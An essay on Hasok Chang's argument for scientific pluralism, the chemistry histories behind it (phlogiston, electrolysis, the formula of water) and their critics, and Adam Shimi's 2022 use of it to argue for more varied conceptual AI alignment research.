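# Hasok Chang's scientific pluralism as a case for diversifying alignment research

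## Chang's argument for keeping rival approaches alive

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people overseeing them. Much of their work is experimental and involves training models, testing them and examining their inner workings. Conceptual alignment research is the more theoretical part, in which researchers try to state what the alignment problem is, clarify its concepts (such as what it would mean for a machine to have a goal) and describe what a solution could look like. These researchers disagree a good deal, and it is often unclear what experiment would settle their disagreements.

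In 2022 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher at the London company Conjecture, argued that the field needed many more conceptual approaches, and he ran an incubator, Refine, to produce them. Shimi drew on histories of chemistry by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge. Chang first studied physics at Caltech, where, he recalled in *Intervista a Hasok Chang* (Campaner, Cerri and Teodorani, December 2025), a lecturer promised to teach the class to calculate and warned them not to ask what anything meant. He later moved to philosophy. In his 2012 book *Is Water H2O?*, Chang uses several episodes from the history of chemistry to argue that a science does better when it deliberately keeps rival approaches going.

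Pluralism here refers to a plurality of research approaches, though in writing about AI the word often refers to the differing values of the people a system serves. Monism is the opposing view that a field has, or should aim for, one correct approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) warns that endorsing plurality in general is not much more informative than an administrator's endorsement of diversity. So it matters exactly what Chang wants several of and what he thinks anyone gains by it.

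### The doctrine, word by word

Chang wants science to have several systems of practice. In *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism*, Chang (2016) defines a system of practice as a coherent set of epistemic (knowledge-related) activities, such as measuring, classifying and explaining, that people perform with certain aims. The idea resembles historian Thomas Kuhn's "paradigm", the framework of theory and method that a scientific community shares, but Chang considers his own more precise and more flexible.

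Chang distinguishes systems by their activities and aims, so two groups of nineteenth-century chemists could both talk about atoms and still belong to different systems. One group weighed substances to find out their composition, while the other passed currents through them and tried to explain why they combine. A system's success therefore depends on its aims. Veigl (2016), in a master's thesis that examines the 2012 book closely, *Scientific Pluralism*, reports that for Chang a system succeeds to the extent that it realises its own epistemic values.

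Chang's full name for his position is "active normative epistemic pluralism". Pluralism here means a commitment to maintaining more than one system of practice in each field. Veigl distinguishes this commitment from plurality, which is only the observation that a field currently contains several approaches. Even a monist who regrets that situation can make the observation.

The commitment is "epistemic" because it concerns only ways of getting knowledge. The philosopher John Dupré holds that science is disunified because the world is disorderly. Chang makes no such claim about the world, and on Veigl's reading, a proof that reality has a single underlying structure would not affect his position. Chang illustrates this with a joke in which a teacher accuses a boy of copying his brother's composition, "My Dog", and the boy answers that it is the same dog. Chang hopes that people will one day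 laugh in the same way at the idea that one reality requires one theory.

"Normative" means that the doctrine concerns how science ought to be. Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters, who edited an influential volume on pluralism in 2006, hold a weaker view than Chang's. They leave open, for each phenomenon, whether a single account is enough, and they are content if it is. Chang, by contrast, would want to reform a field that had only one system.

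Chang's pluralism is "active" in that he wants people to cultivate rival approaches rather than wait for them to appear. Ross (2025), in *Pluralism, Truth and Synthesis*, records Chang's complaint that the position of Kellert and colleagues is too passive. Chang gives part of the work to historians and philosophers, who can recover abandoned science and extend it. He has tried this himself. Following instructions from 1806, he grew a branching tree of silver by placing a copper wire in silver nitrate solution, a result that he says surprises many professional chemists.

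### What the plurality is for

In *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, a critical study of Chang's history, Kusch (2015) identifies three general motivations for pluralism in the book. The first is that the world is inexhaustibly complex, so several approaches serve us better than one. The second is political. Liberal democracy is the best form of political organisation and pluralism is central to it, so pluralism should also be central to science, which is a polity of sorts. The third is the failure of reductionism, the programme of explaining things by ever more basic parts. Chang thinks that the series of more basic units has no end, and that wholes are sometimes simpler than their parts.

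These arguments are not equally strong. Democracies let parties compete partly because citizens have interests and a right to have them represented, but theories have no interests or rights. If reductionism has failed, that is a reason to have different theories for cells and economies, but not obviously a reason to have two rival theories of the cell. Complexity can be a reason to keep rival theories within a field, but only if they capture different parts of it. Veigl also considers Chang's related argument from the maturity of science circular, because Chang describes a mature science as a pluralist one and then offers maturity as a reason for pluralism.

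Chang's argument therefore depends mostly on the specific benefits of pluralism. He sorts them into benefits of toleration, which a field gets from letting systems exist side by side, and benefits of interaction, which it gets when the systems compete, borrow from each other or combine.

The most straightforward benefit of toleration is insurance. Suppose a field has three theories, one of which is right, and its members give them probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent. If they drop all but the favourite, there is a 60 per cent chance that they have dropped the right one. Chang argues that scientists should watch every theory with a non-negligible probability for "signs of life" as evidence comes in. He draws on Larry Laudan, who pointed to the many past theories that succeeded for a time and turned out false, and Kyle Stanford, who pointed to the alternatives that scientists of the day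 had failed to conceive. Stanford's point implies that some of the probability belongs to theories nobody has thought of yet, which is a reason to invent rivals as well as to preserve them. Chang's book gives physicists' heavy commitment to string theory as an example of a field hedging too little.

A monist can accept all of this. Someone who believes in one final truth should still hedge while the truth is unknown, and can stop once it is known, so insurance alone supports only a temporary pluralism. Watching a theory is also different from cultivating it. Watching takes little effort, but a theory nobody works on will show few signs of promise.

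Keeping several systems also lets one make up for the limits of another. Physicists use classical mechanics for some problems and quantum mechanics for others, even though the two conflict at a deep level. A system may also suit one aim better than another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, climate scientists build different simulations for predicting global averages and for studying regional change. Unlike the insurance argument, this one holds even if one theory proves correct, because a correct theory can still be poorly suited to some purposes.

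Chang also values having several ways to meet the same aim. His example is quantum mechanics, which physicists can learn in the formulations of Heisenberg, Schrödinger, Dirac, Feynman or Bohm. Each gives a different insight, and Chang acknowledges that part of the attraction is enjoyment. Veigl seems right to doubt that enjoyment will persuade anyone who finds monism beautiful, but the point about insight is harder to dismiss.

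One benefit of interaction is integration, which means combining systems for a task that none could do alone. Chang's example is satellite navigation, which uses Newtonian physics to keep the satellites in place, quantum mechanics for their atomic clocks, and relativity to correct those clocks, then gives the person on the ground directions as if the earth were flat. Another benefit is co-optation, in which one system borrows from another. Antoine Lavoisier, for example, built his oxygen chemistry partly on results from supporters of phlogiston, the substance they believed burning things gave off. Chang argues that systems need to borrow because each works under constraints that may stop its members from developing what would help them.

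Chang argues that a rival approach helps expose weak arguments, and that its successes draw attention to aims one's own side has neglected. He would keep even failing systems around, as reminders of worthwhile aims that nobody has yet achieved. In *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism* (2024), he takes an example from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, posed a problem for nineteenth-century thermodynamics. Feyerabend argued that specialists in thermodynamics would not have found the problem without a rival, the kinetic theory, which treats heat as molecular motion and yielded predictions that experimenters could test. Chang allows that one could dispute the history but finds the general point plausible.

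Maintaining rival approaches takes money and talent, and Chang himself says that science needs as many of the best systems "as we can afford to maintain". According to Veigl, Chang plays down the expense in his 2012 book by arguing that exploratory research often needs little beyond some salaries and academic freedom, and that reviving an abandoned theory costs more than maintaining it would have. Veigl does not think this holds for modern laboratory science, which needs expensive instruments, but grants that it has some force for theoretical work.

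### Kuhn, Feyerabend and the uses of single-mindedness

The Brownian motion example is part of an old dispute between Kuhn and Feyerabend that Chang reopened in 2024. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn praised "normal science", in which a whole field accepts one paradigm and works on the puzzles it sets. He thought this concentration was productive and also self-correcting, because detailed work under a paradigm eventually turns up anomalies it cannot handle, which lead to a crisis and a revolution. Feyerabend read a draft and objected, in several very long letters, that a field with one paradigm loses all the tests that only a rival would suggest. In a later paper he asked where the next paradigm is supposed to come from if normal science is as uniform as Kuhn describes.

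Chang thinks Kuhn and Feyerabend were closer than their tone implies. Feyerabend came to defend the autonomy of different traditions, which are often monist internally, and Kuhn needed competing paradigms at least during revolutions. Drawing on both, Chang proposes a tolerant pluralism in which each group may believe only in its own approach and pursue it as obsessively as Kuhn wanted, provided that no group can suppress the others. He thinks such a group needs "protection and autonomy" but sees no reason why it should also need a monopoly.

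A field can be plural even if none of its researchers are pluralists, as long as those who allocate its posts and money are even-handed. It will still have the insurance that comes from keeping several approaches alive. Interactive pluralism, which Chang considers the higher form, demands more of researchers. They may still think their own system is superior, but not in a way that makes the others seem unworthy of their attention. They must also be able to understand one another, which Veigl points out requires some shared language.

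Chang does not fully resolve the tension between engaging with rival approaches and concentrating on one's own. The productivity Kuhn admired came from people who did not spend their days on rival frameworks, and studying another group's work takes time from a researcher's own. The right amount of interaction presumably varies from field to field. On dividing resources, Chang remarks only that democracies with competing interests know how to make such decisions "imperfectly yet reasonably". This offers little guidance to a funder who adopted the doctrine, since nearly all of their decisions would be of this kind.

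### Relativism, and the case of astrology

Chang has repeatedly answered the charge that his pluralism amounts to relativism, the view that any system is as good as any other. The charge arises because he defends keeping several incompatible systems, each successful by its own values. In the 2012 book he replaces Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes" with "many things go". He describes relativists there as renouncing judgement and commitment, while pluralists judge systems as scientists normally would but recognise the second-best and perhaps the third-best as well as the best. He also considers relativism passive, because relativists treat existing alternatives as equals, whereas a pluralist who finds no alternatives tries to create some. Chang has since softened the contrast a little, granting that relativists too can allow some judgement of comparative merit.

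In the latest version of his argument, Chang compares science to a democracy. He told Campaner and colleagues that the pluralist looks for the plausible alternatives and keeps "a reasonable number of them in play". Citizens of a working democracy do not need to trust any one party because they trust elections, and he believes that scientific institutions could support something similar.

Political parties compete under a vote count that all of them accept, and Ross argues that Chang has no equivalent. Judging that a system is failing, and not merely different, requires standards independent of the systems being judged, but each research community will interpret those standards through its own. For example, demanding good explanations settles little between two groups that disagree about what explains what. Ross concludes that Chang cannot draw a firm line between differences that a field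 should tolerate and conflicts that it must resolve. Ross would drop the claim that plurality makes science succeed and instead credit the friction between approaches whose members are all striving for the truth. Chang already accepts part of this under the heading of competition. They still disagree about whether the friction would survive if researchers stopped believing that only one side could be right.

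Anish Seal has recently pressed the objection using the example of astrology. Chang wants his doctrine to exclude such practices, but Seal argues that he assumes it can do this and never demonstrates it. Any pluralist who uses epistemic values to mark the limits of science faces the same problem, because they have to say, without being arbitrary, whose interpretation of those values is legitimate. People with different basic commitments about knowledge will interpret even a familiar value like predictive power differently. Seal draws on hinge epistemology, which goes back to Wittgenstein and holds that all inquiry depends on some commitments that the inquirers do not themselves test. If people disagree about those commitments, further evidence will not resolve the disagreement.

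For example, an astrologer might tell a client to expect a difficult year at work, and count the prediction as a success when the client agrees in December that it was one. An astronomer would refuse to count it, because nobody said beforehand what would have made it false. The astronomer is surely right, but the rule that a prediction must be able to fail is part of the astronomer's practice, and the pluralist has promised not to judge every system by the standards of one.

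Chang's later work offers a partial solution by tying truth to "operational coherence", which Campaner and colleagues explain as the coordination of activities towards an aim. Casting horoscopes is badly coordinated with the aim of forecasting events, but it may be fairly well coordinated with the aim of giving clients a sense of direction. So the test can be used to judge practices only after someone has chosen the aim, and Chang insists that science has many aims.

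Chang's pluralism therefore gives funders reasons to back more than one approach, but no test for choosing which ones. They have to bring standards from elsewhere and defend them as a choice. A funder who wants reliable forecasts can reject astrology for failing to provide them, but choosing is much harder in a young field whose members disagree about what would count as progress. Chang told Campaner and colleagues that temperature proved to be a coherent quantity over a long history of work with thermometers, but that nobody yet knows whether happiness is one. Funders have to commit money before the work that could settle such questions is done.

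Co-optation might serve as a partial substitute for an entry test. If outsiders keep finding uses for a group's work, they are judging it by their own standards, so no one has to settle whose standards are correct. The phlogiston chemists would have passed, since Lavoisier himself borrowed from them. But a group that started last year has not had time to produce work that others have used, and mistakes can also spread through borrowing.

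## The chemistry behind the argument, and what historians dispute

Chang's 2012 book follows the question of whether water is H2O through three episodes in chemistry between the 1760s and the 1860s. Chang thinks chemists lost by settling on one theory in the dispute over phlogiston, and gained by keeping several theories going for decades in the studies of electrolysis and atomic weights. The phlogiston story made Chang a pluralist, and it has drawn most of the historians' criticism.

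### Phlogiston

Many eighteenth-century chemists thought the light and heat of a fire came from phlogiston, a latent fire that combustible things contain and release as they burn. The idea became much more useful when they applied it to metals. A metal can turn into a crumbly "calx" (rust, for example, which chemists now call an oxide), and they took this to be the same process as burning and breathing, a loss of phlogiston. If so, adding phlogiston to a calx should restore the metal. Smelters had in effect been doing this for centuries by heating ore with charcoal, which burns well and so ought to be rich in phlogiston. The theory also explained why metals are all shiny, malleable and good conductors, since it held that they all contain phlogiston.

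In 1783 the English chemist Joseph Priestley put a calx of lead into a jar of "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, which he took to be phlogiston. The jar stood upside down over water, and he heated the calx with a burning glass. He expected the calx to absorb the gas and become metal. The calx did turn into metal, and water rose in the jar to replace the gas that had disappeared.

Lavoisier already held that a calx is a metal combined with another gas, the one he named oxygen. Priestley's result troubled him until he learned that Henry Cavendish had made water by exploding that gas with inflammable air. He then proposed that water is a compound of the two. In Priestley's jar the hydrogen had taken the oxygen out of the calx, and the two had formed water, which fell unnoticed into the water below. Repeating the experiment over mercury did yield some water. But Cavendish had an answer too.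 He now held that inflammable air was water with an excess of phlogiston and that oxygen was water with a deficit, which left two accounts of how water forms:

- hydrogen + oxygen → water
- phlogisticated water + dephlogisticated water → water

Chang (2012) points out in *Water* that both accounts fit the experiment. He also thinks the usual objections to phlogiston are weaker than they look. One objection is that metals gain weight when they turn into calx, although they are supposed to be losing phlogiston. Priestley and the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan replied that the metal takes up water as it gives off phlogiston. Another objection is that nobody had isolated phlogiston, but the same was true of caloric, the weightless fluid of heat that Lavoisier listed among his elements and used to explain why fires are hot. Lavoisier also wrongly thought that all acids contained oxygen.

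Chang concludes that chemists had no good reason to abandon phlogiston altogether, and that they lost something when they did. They stopped asking why metals are alike and, according to the leading Victorian chemist William Odling, cut short some early progress towards a theory of chemical energy. The American chemist G. N. Lewis remarked in 1926 that oxidation and reduction had turned out to be the loss and gain of an almost weightless substance after all, the electron. Chang counts at least 23 eighteenth-century authors who connected phlogiston with electricity, one of whom proposed in 1780 to rename it "electron". He imagines that if nineteenth-century physicists had tried to draw phlogiston out of metals, they would have discovered the photoelectric effect using ultraviolet light and made cathode rays using metal electrodes in a vacuum, long before J. J. Thomson identified the electron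 in the 1890s.

### Electrolysis and the distance problem

In 1800 Alessandro Volta announced the battery, and soon afterwards William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle used one to decompose water. The only products were hydrogen and oxygen, which supported Lavoisier's view that water is a compound of the two. But the hydrogen appeared at one wire and the oxygen at the other, almost two inches away. If the current was breaking each particle of water in two, both gases should have appeared in the same place. Chang calls this the distance problem. Later experimenters stretched the gap to three feet.

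Johann Wilhelm Ritter, a German chemist, concluded that water was an element and that the current was not breaking it up. In his view, water combined with positive electricity at one wire to make oxygen and with negative electricity at the other to make hydrogen, so the gases came out in different places. If negative electricity is phlogiston, Ritter's theory is the same as Cavendish's.

Lavoisier's followers had three main replies. Gaspard Monge suggested an imbalance, in which the current removes one constituent from the water around each wire and leaves an excess of the other. Others proposed an invisible transport, in which electricity entering the water takes one part of a particle, frees the other part on the spot, and carries the first part to the opposite wire. The most popular reply was Theodor Grotthuss's chain of water molecules, each with a positive hydrogen end and a negative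 oxygen end. The negative wire takes the hydrogen from the nearest molecule, the remaining oxygen takes hydrogen from the next molecule, and so on down the line until oxygen is left over at the far wire.

None of these replies won general agreement. Michael Faraday was criticising all of them by the 1830s, and Rudolf Clausius later argued that chance alone must keep some water molecules broken apart. Electrochemists kept disputing the theory while their experimental methods became fairly standard, and Chang thinks they were right not to settle on one theory.

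In the 1880s Svante Arrhenius proposed that some of the molecules in a solution are already split into charged ions before any current flows. In Chang's account, Arrhenius drew on three rival systems. Jöns Jacob Berzelius contributed the idea of charged constituents, Faraday had weakened the assumption that everything happens through electrostatic attraction to the wires, and Clausius contributed the idea that molecules split spontaneously. Chang infers that if any one of these systems had held a monopoly, Arrhenius could not have made the discovery, at least by the route he took.

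On the modern account, the hydrogen and oxygen that appear together come from different molecules. At the negative wire, water molecules or hydrogen ions take up electrons and form hydrogen gas. At the positive wire, water molecules or hydroxide ions give up electrons and form oxygen. Ions drifting through the liquid keep the charges in balance. The process uses up water, so Lavoisier was right that water is a compound. The mistake was to assume that each molecule had to release both gases at once.

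Two details fit Chang's moral less well. Mainstream chemists had excluded Ritter, by Chang's own account without refuting him, yet electrochemistry flourished and Arrhenius needed nothing from Ritter. The plurality that helped was among people who mostly agreed that water was a compound. Arrhenius also recalled that when he described his theory to his professor, Per Cleve, Cleve called it very interesting and said goodbye. Cleve later explained that he had seen so many theories come and go that he expected this one to disappear too. So people in a field with many theories can have good reason to ignore a new one.

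### HO or H2O

Chemists who accepted that water contains hydrogen and oxygen still had to find out how many atoms of each. They knew that 1 gram of hydrogen combines with 8 grams of oxygen. If the formula is HO, there is one oxygen atom for every hydrogen atom, so an oxygen atom must weigh 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If the formula is H2O, there are half as many oxygen atoms as hydrogen atoms, so each oxygen atom must weigh 16 times as much. In general, for a formula with *n* atoms of hydrogen and *m* of oxygen, an oxygen atom weighs 8*n*/*m* times as much as a hydrogen atom. Any formula therefore fits the measurements if oxygen is given the right atomic weight, so chemists could not work out the formula without already knowing the atomic weights, or the reverse.

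Studying more compounds does not help by itself. Hydrogen peroxide has 16 grams of oxygen to 1 of hydrogen. A chemist who gives oxygen a weight of 8 will write it HO2, and one who prefers 16 will write it with equal numbers of the two atoms. The same freedom existed for the metals. Leopold Gmelin and Berzelius used different weights for both silver and oxygen, and neither used the modern combination:

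| | Hydrogen | Oxygen | Silver | Water | Silver oxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmelin | 1 | 8 | 108 | HO | AgO |
| Berzelius (1826) | 1 | 16 | 216 | H2O | AgO |
| Modern values | 1 | 16 | 108 | H2O | Ag2O |

All three rows give 13.5 grams of silver for each gram of oxygen in silver oxide, so no weighing could choose between them.

John Dalton, who introduced the chemical atomic theory, broke the circle with a rule of simplicity. He knew of only one compound of hydrogen and oxygen, water, so he assumed it had the simplest formula, HO. Amedeo Avogadro used volumes instead. Two litres of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen, which suggests H2O if equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of particles. But if those particles were single atoms, the reaction should make one litre of steam, and it makes two. Avogadro saved his assumption by supposing that the particles of both gases are pairs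 of atoms, so that two H2 and one O2 yield two H2O. Most chemists thought this arbitrary because they saw no reason why like atoms should pair up, or why they should stop at two. Those who explained bonding by opposite charges had a particular reason to object, because two hydrogen atoms would both be positive and should repel each other.

Chang sorts the chemists of the period into five systems of practice. Those in the weight-only system analysed substances by weight and explained little. Those in the electrochemical dualistic system ranked elements by the electrode at which each appeared in electrolysis, and explained reactions by electrical attraction. Chemists in Avogadro's physical volume–weight system tried to find the real make-up of molecules. Organic chemists in the substitution–type system set that aim aside for a while and classified compounds by what could replace what. Those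 in the geometric–structural system, often inspired by the study of crystals, tried to find the actual shapes of molecules.

Substitution was important in working out the formula of water. Alexander Williamson treated alcohol as water with one hydrogen replaced by an ethyl group, and ether as water with both replaced. This is much easier to understand if a water molecule has two hydrogen atoms rather than one. By the 1860s chemists also had the concept of valency, the number of bonds an atom can form (one for hydrogen, two for oxygen, four for carbon). This let them read the substitution chemists' classification schemes as models of real molecules. The resulting formulas matched the ones from gas volumes, and chemists could give them shapes, so the last three systems converged on H2O.

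Someone who favours only temporary pluralism could accept this whole story, since the rivals contributed and chemists then agreed. Chang replies that something was lost in the agreement, because structural chemists gave up explaining why bonds form and break. Electrochemists kept pursuing that aim and helped to found physical chemistry, though a good explanation came only with quantum mechanics. August Kekulé, famous for the ring structure of benzene, still thought that whether atoms exist was a question for metaphysics.

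### Was there a phlogiston system to save?

Kusch accepts for the sake of argument that the experiments alone did not settle the case against phlogiston, but he disputes nearly everything else in Chang's account of the episode. His most damaging objection is that phlogiston chemistry was never one system. A system of practice has to be coherent, but the people who used the word "phlogiston" had different methods, aims and theories. For example, Kirwan thought that inflammable air and oxygen combine to form "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), while Cavendish thought they form water. Lavoisier used Cavendish's view against Kirwan, who conceded defeat in 1791.

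This undermines the story about electrons. Chang needs phlogiston to be a weightless fluid related to electricity, but Kirwan and at times Cavendish identified it with a gas that chemists could collect and weigh. Those who did link phlogiston to electricity disagreed about what either of them was. The leading expert on the connection, the Dutch scientist Martinus van Marum, adopted Lavoisier's theory in 1785 because he found it better suited to his electrical research. It is hard to see who would have kept working on the promising version of phlogiston.

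Chang also argues that the change to oxygen was slow, and lists prominent chemists who held out or never made up their minds. Kusch answers with the historian Carleton Perrin's figures for France, where 45 authors had accepted Lavoisier's main ideas by 1789 and 24 more did so in the 1790s, while only six went on resisting after 1789. Three of the people on Chang's list were dead by 1786. *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution* quotes Priestley himself, who wrote in 1796 that few revolutions in science had been so great, so sudden and so general. Other countries moved later, and Klein's *A Revolution that never happened* (2014) allows some twenty years after 1789 for general acceptance. But the speed of the change does not settle much, because people may change their minds slowly when they have good reasons to doubt or when the news reaches them late.

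Kusch's main argument is that by the 1790s chemists had good reasons to trust Lavoisier's side. Scientists take most of what they know from other people, so they need reasons to believe some colleagues over others. In Germany, for example, supporters of phlogiston claimed that freshly made mercury calx gives off no oxygen when heated. Lavoisier's supporters heated it and found oxygen. The phlogiston side then said that the oxygen came from absorbed water and would not appear if the calx were dried properly. Since they took any oxygen as proof of poor drying, no result could have proved them wrong. In 1793 Sigismund Hermbstädt broke the deadlock by heating calx that included samples from his opponents in front of more than a dozen witnesses, and resistance faded within months.

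Jacoby, in *The Chemical Revolution and Perspectivism*, thinks there was also a more direct reason to prefer oxygen. Chemists on both sides already trusted the balance, and Lavoisier's way of judging evidence fitted that shared practice better. Klein likewise finds that the two sides agreed about what chemical substances are and how to study them, which is why chemists could switch so easily. Chang, by contrast, had called the two systems incommensurable, meaning that they lacked common standards for comparison. *Hasok Chang*, Chalmers's (2013) largely favourable review of the book, also cites earlier work by Klein and Wolfgang Lefèvre arguing that Lavoisier's revolution was limited in extent.

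In a 2015 reply, Chang granted Klein that Lavoisier had not drastically changed chemists' view of which substances exist, but maintained that the two sides differed in method. He still held that Lavoisier's victory was slow and incomplete, and denied that chemists had overwhelmingly good reasons to trust Lavoisier's allies over the supporters of phlogiston.

Even if Kusch is right about trust, his argument mainly concerns what a chemist in 1795 should have believed. Chang's case for hedging depends only on whether a field can have good reason to keep a few people working on a theory that most of its members rightly think false, and it can. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, takes a middle position that seems about right. He argues that it was rational for chemists to drop phlogiston and would also have been rational to keep it. But he thinks the benefits Chang imagines were unlikely,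 because the view that phlogiston was hydrogen was fairly well entrenched by the early nineteenth century. Chemists who kept phlogiston would probably have used the word as another name for hydrogen.

### From three histories to a rule

Chang's claim about the electron depends on four guesses, namely that someone would have kept the electrical version of phlogiston alive, that someone would have tried to extract it from metals, that they would have had a good enough vacuum, and that they would have recognised what they had found. If each had an even chance, independently of the others, all four would have happened one time in sixteen. Gordin (2014), in *The Tory Interpretation of History*, objects that Chang counts only the gains. Work on phlogiston would have taken people and money from other research, which might have delayed spectral analysis or the concept of entropy. Gordin also objects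 that we can recognise phlogiston's lost promise only because we know about electrons. A funder in 1790 could not have used that knowledge to decide which theory to keep.

The histories of electrolysis and atomic weights are better evidence, because several systems actually coexisted and historians can trace who borrowed what. But neither history has a comparison case, so nobody knows how quickly a more united electrochemistry would have reached the theory of ions, and eighty years is not obviously fast. Chang claims that Arrhenius could not have made his discovery by the same path without the rival systems. That is probably true, but something similar is true of almost any discovery. The rivals may also have survived because the problem was hard, and progress may have come mostly from new instruments and better data.

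Three episodes from one science are a small sample, and Chang did not pick them at random. He regards Lavoisier, Newton and Einstein as exceptions to a generally plural history, but they are awkward for his view that a single dominant system is unhealthy. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Chang (2010) also argues that when philosophers cannot make sense of an episode, historians may have described it wrongly. That is a reasonable way to find errors, but a history revised with the help of a philosophical view is weaker evidence for that view.

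The reviewers also doubt some of the details. Schummer (2013), in *Hasok Chang*, admires the book but thinks the division into five atomic systems is too neat. He notes that Chang calls them "contemporary fictions". Schummer and Gordin both find the treatment of Ritter thin, and Gordin notes that Chang cites none of Ritter's original German writings. If the number of systems depends partly on how a historian draws the boundaries between them, it is harder to say how much plurality a field had, let alone needed.

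Kuhn came close to claiming that a science needs a single paradigm to make steady progress. The cases refute that strong claim, because one counterexample is enough and nineteenth-century electrochemistry looks like one. They also show how borrowing between rivals can work, but not how often plurality helps or how many approaches a field should maintain.

Schummer credits the success of atomic chemistry to the rival groups' shared commitment to operationalization, which means making the choices that turn a vague problem into one that people can work on. Each group tied the atom to something a chemist could do in a laboratory, such as weighing a compound or replacing one part of it with another. Electrochemists also shared experimental methods while they argued about theory. Ritter and Grotthuss disagreed about whether water was an element, but they could pass a current through it and collect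 the same gases. So Chang's best cases support keeping rival theories where researchers can check one another's results, and they are weaker evidence for fields where such checks aren't possible.

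## Shimi's use of Chang and the Refine incubator, 2022

Shimi based his case for more varied alignment research on Chang's histories of electrolysis and atomic weights, and left phlogiston alone. He presented it on 20 July 2022 in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, together with his plan for Refine. The argument has three premises:

1. None of the current approaches to alignment looks likely to provide a full solution.
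2. In difficult areas of science, important discoveries often come from partial evidence that many different approaches reveal, and that someone may later combine.
3. Alignment is difficult in this way.

Shimi concludes that the field needs many more people, working from many more angles.

The first premise alone would justify more work of any kind, including on existing approaches. Shimi prefers new ones because, as he argues in Conjecture's April 2022 essay *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, any one angle on a problem often brings diminishing returns. Suppose the first researcher on an approach finds ten useful things, and each later one finds half as many as the last. The fourth would find about one, but would find two by being the first to work on a new approach that was only a fifth as fruitful. For this reason Shimi thinks people miss something when they ask which alignment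 researcher they would most like ten copies of.

A "productive mistake" is a wrong or incomplete idea that still moves research forward. Copernicus's astronomy, for example, at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Shimi adapted the term from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied his friend Yutaka Taniyama's gift for "making many mistakes, mostly in the right direction". Shimi applied the idea to alignment research. He doubted that anyone would build a brain-like AI before other kinds, but he valued Steve Byrnes's work on brain-like AI because it brought results from neuroscience into the field. He had similar doubts about half a dozen other lines of work, but wanted more effort put into all of them.

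Commenters on the essay raised some good objections. One observed that many ideas that first looked like garbage really were garbage, and asked what had distinguished the good ones at the time. Shimi's examples don't show this, because he chose ideas that had succeeded. Commenters also pointed out that alignment researchers need ideas that help with one particular problem, while a historian can call an idea productive if it led to anything important. A further worry was that people who aim directly for variety will abandon careful thinking too early. Another commenter wanted a few people to try to prove that alignment is impossible. A consistent pluralist should probably accept such attempts, and the commenter said Shimi was open to them.

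The third premise relies on a June essay, *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022), which describes six assumptions that scientists and engineers often make without noticing. Shimi expected these assumptions to fail for alignment. Nobody knew how capable a future AI might be, whereas a bridge designer knows roughly what load to plan for. Researchers could not study such a system directly, because none existed yet, and they might not get a second try if the first went badly. They also could not assume that the future would resemble the present, that they could isolate the system from the rest of the world, or that it would respond simply to their interventions.

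This is a good argument that alignment is hard, but it does not show that alignment is hard in the way nineteenth-century chemistry was. Chemists had plenty of water and could repeat an experiment as often as they liked. Shimi's other historical source, Adrian Currie's book *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, fits somewhat better because it concerns sciences such as archaeology and geology, where researchers cannot observe the events they study. However, those researchers can still revise a mistaken reconstruction.

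Shimi gave three reasons why the field had so few approaches. Newcomers mostly learned from established researchers, through programmes such as SERI MATS, and absorbed their mentors' assumptions about what the problem was. People also overestimated what a newcomer needed. Shimi thought good conceptual work did not require knowing all the earlier literature, mastering mathematics and philosophy, or having a background in machine learning. Finally, people who started on their own got almost no feedback. The Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, gave little even to established researchers. The lack of feedback is hard to solve without making the first problem worse, because the people best able to give feedback were the mentors whose assumptions Shimi wanted newcomers to avoid.

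### When plurality is worth having

A week later Shimi asked when a field should want several lines of research. He pictures a problem as a space with many dimensions, where evidence lies scattered or in clusters he calls veins. People cannot see the whole space at once. Each operationalization gives a simplified view that makes some of the evidence easier to find and hides the rest. He then distinguishes four levels at which research can be plural.

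At the individual level, one researcher or school uses many methods. Shimi borrows an example from Currie, in which archaeologists reconstructed the sacrifice of two men in the fifth-century Maya city of Tikal. They drew on damage to the bones, isotopes that indicated where the men came from, missionaries' reports, oral traditions, buildings and images. Shimi thinks combining methods is worthwhile when evidence is thinly spread. Einstein and Boltzmann did well with few methods, and he attributes this to the strong general principles that guided them.

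Approach pluralism means trying several approaches to a problem that everyone has made concrete in the same way. Shimi's example is the rival theories of electrolysis. He expects approach pluralism to help when evidence lies in more than one place. He concedes that Newtonian mechanics got far enough with one approach to send rockets into space.

At the operationalization level, researchers make the problem itself concrete in different ways, as in Shimi's example of the five systems of atomic chemistry. He thinks a field should keep several operationalizations if each is reasonably productive, even when one is clearly the best. His counterexample is comparative linguistics, which reconstructs lost languages such as Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of most European languages. Linguists have relied on one method, which attributes similarities between languages to a common ancestor and most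 differences to changes in sound. The method has been very successful, and later evidence has confirmed some highly specific predictions.

Problem pluralism means working on problems besides the original one. Shimi could not find a historical example where this helped, and he generally advised against it. Researchers with several problems to choose from will drift towards the easier ones, and in alignment, he wrote, "you actually have to solve the problem". He would make an exception where evidence about another problem also bears on the original one.

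It can be hard to tell a new operationalization from a new problem. Someone who makes alignment concrete by studying today's neural networks may solve a problem that has little to do with much more capable systems. Two days later, in another essay for Conjecture, Shimi tried to address this by proposing a common description of the alignment problem, "unbounded atomic optimization". Optimization here means pushing the world towards some set of states. It is unbounded if nobody knows how powerful it may become, and atomic if nobody can in practice interrupt it. Researchers could then produce new approaches by assuming a particular kind of AI, choosing one point at which to intervene, or borrowing methods from a field with a similar problem. Shimi acknowledged that the description assumes alignment is hard, which some researchers dispute.

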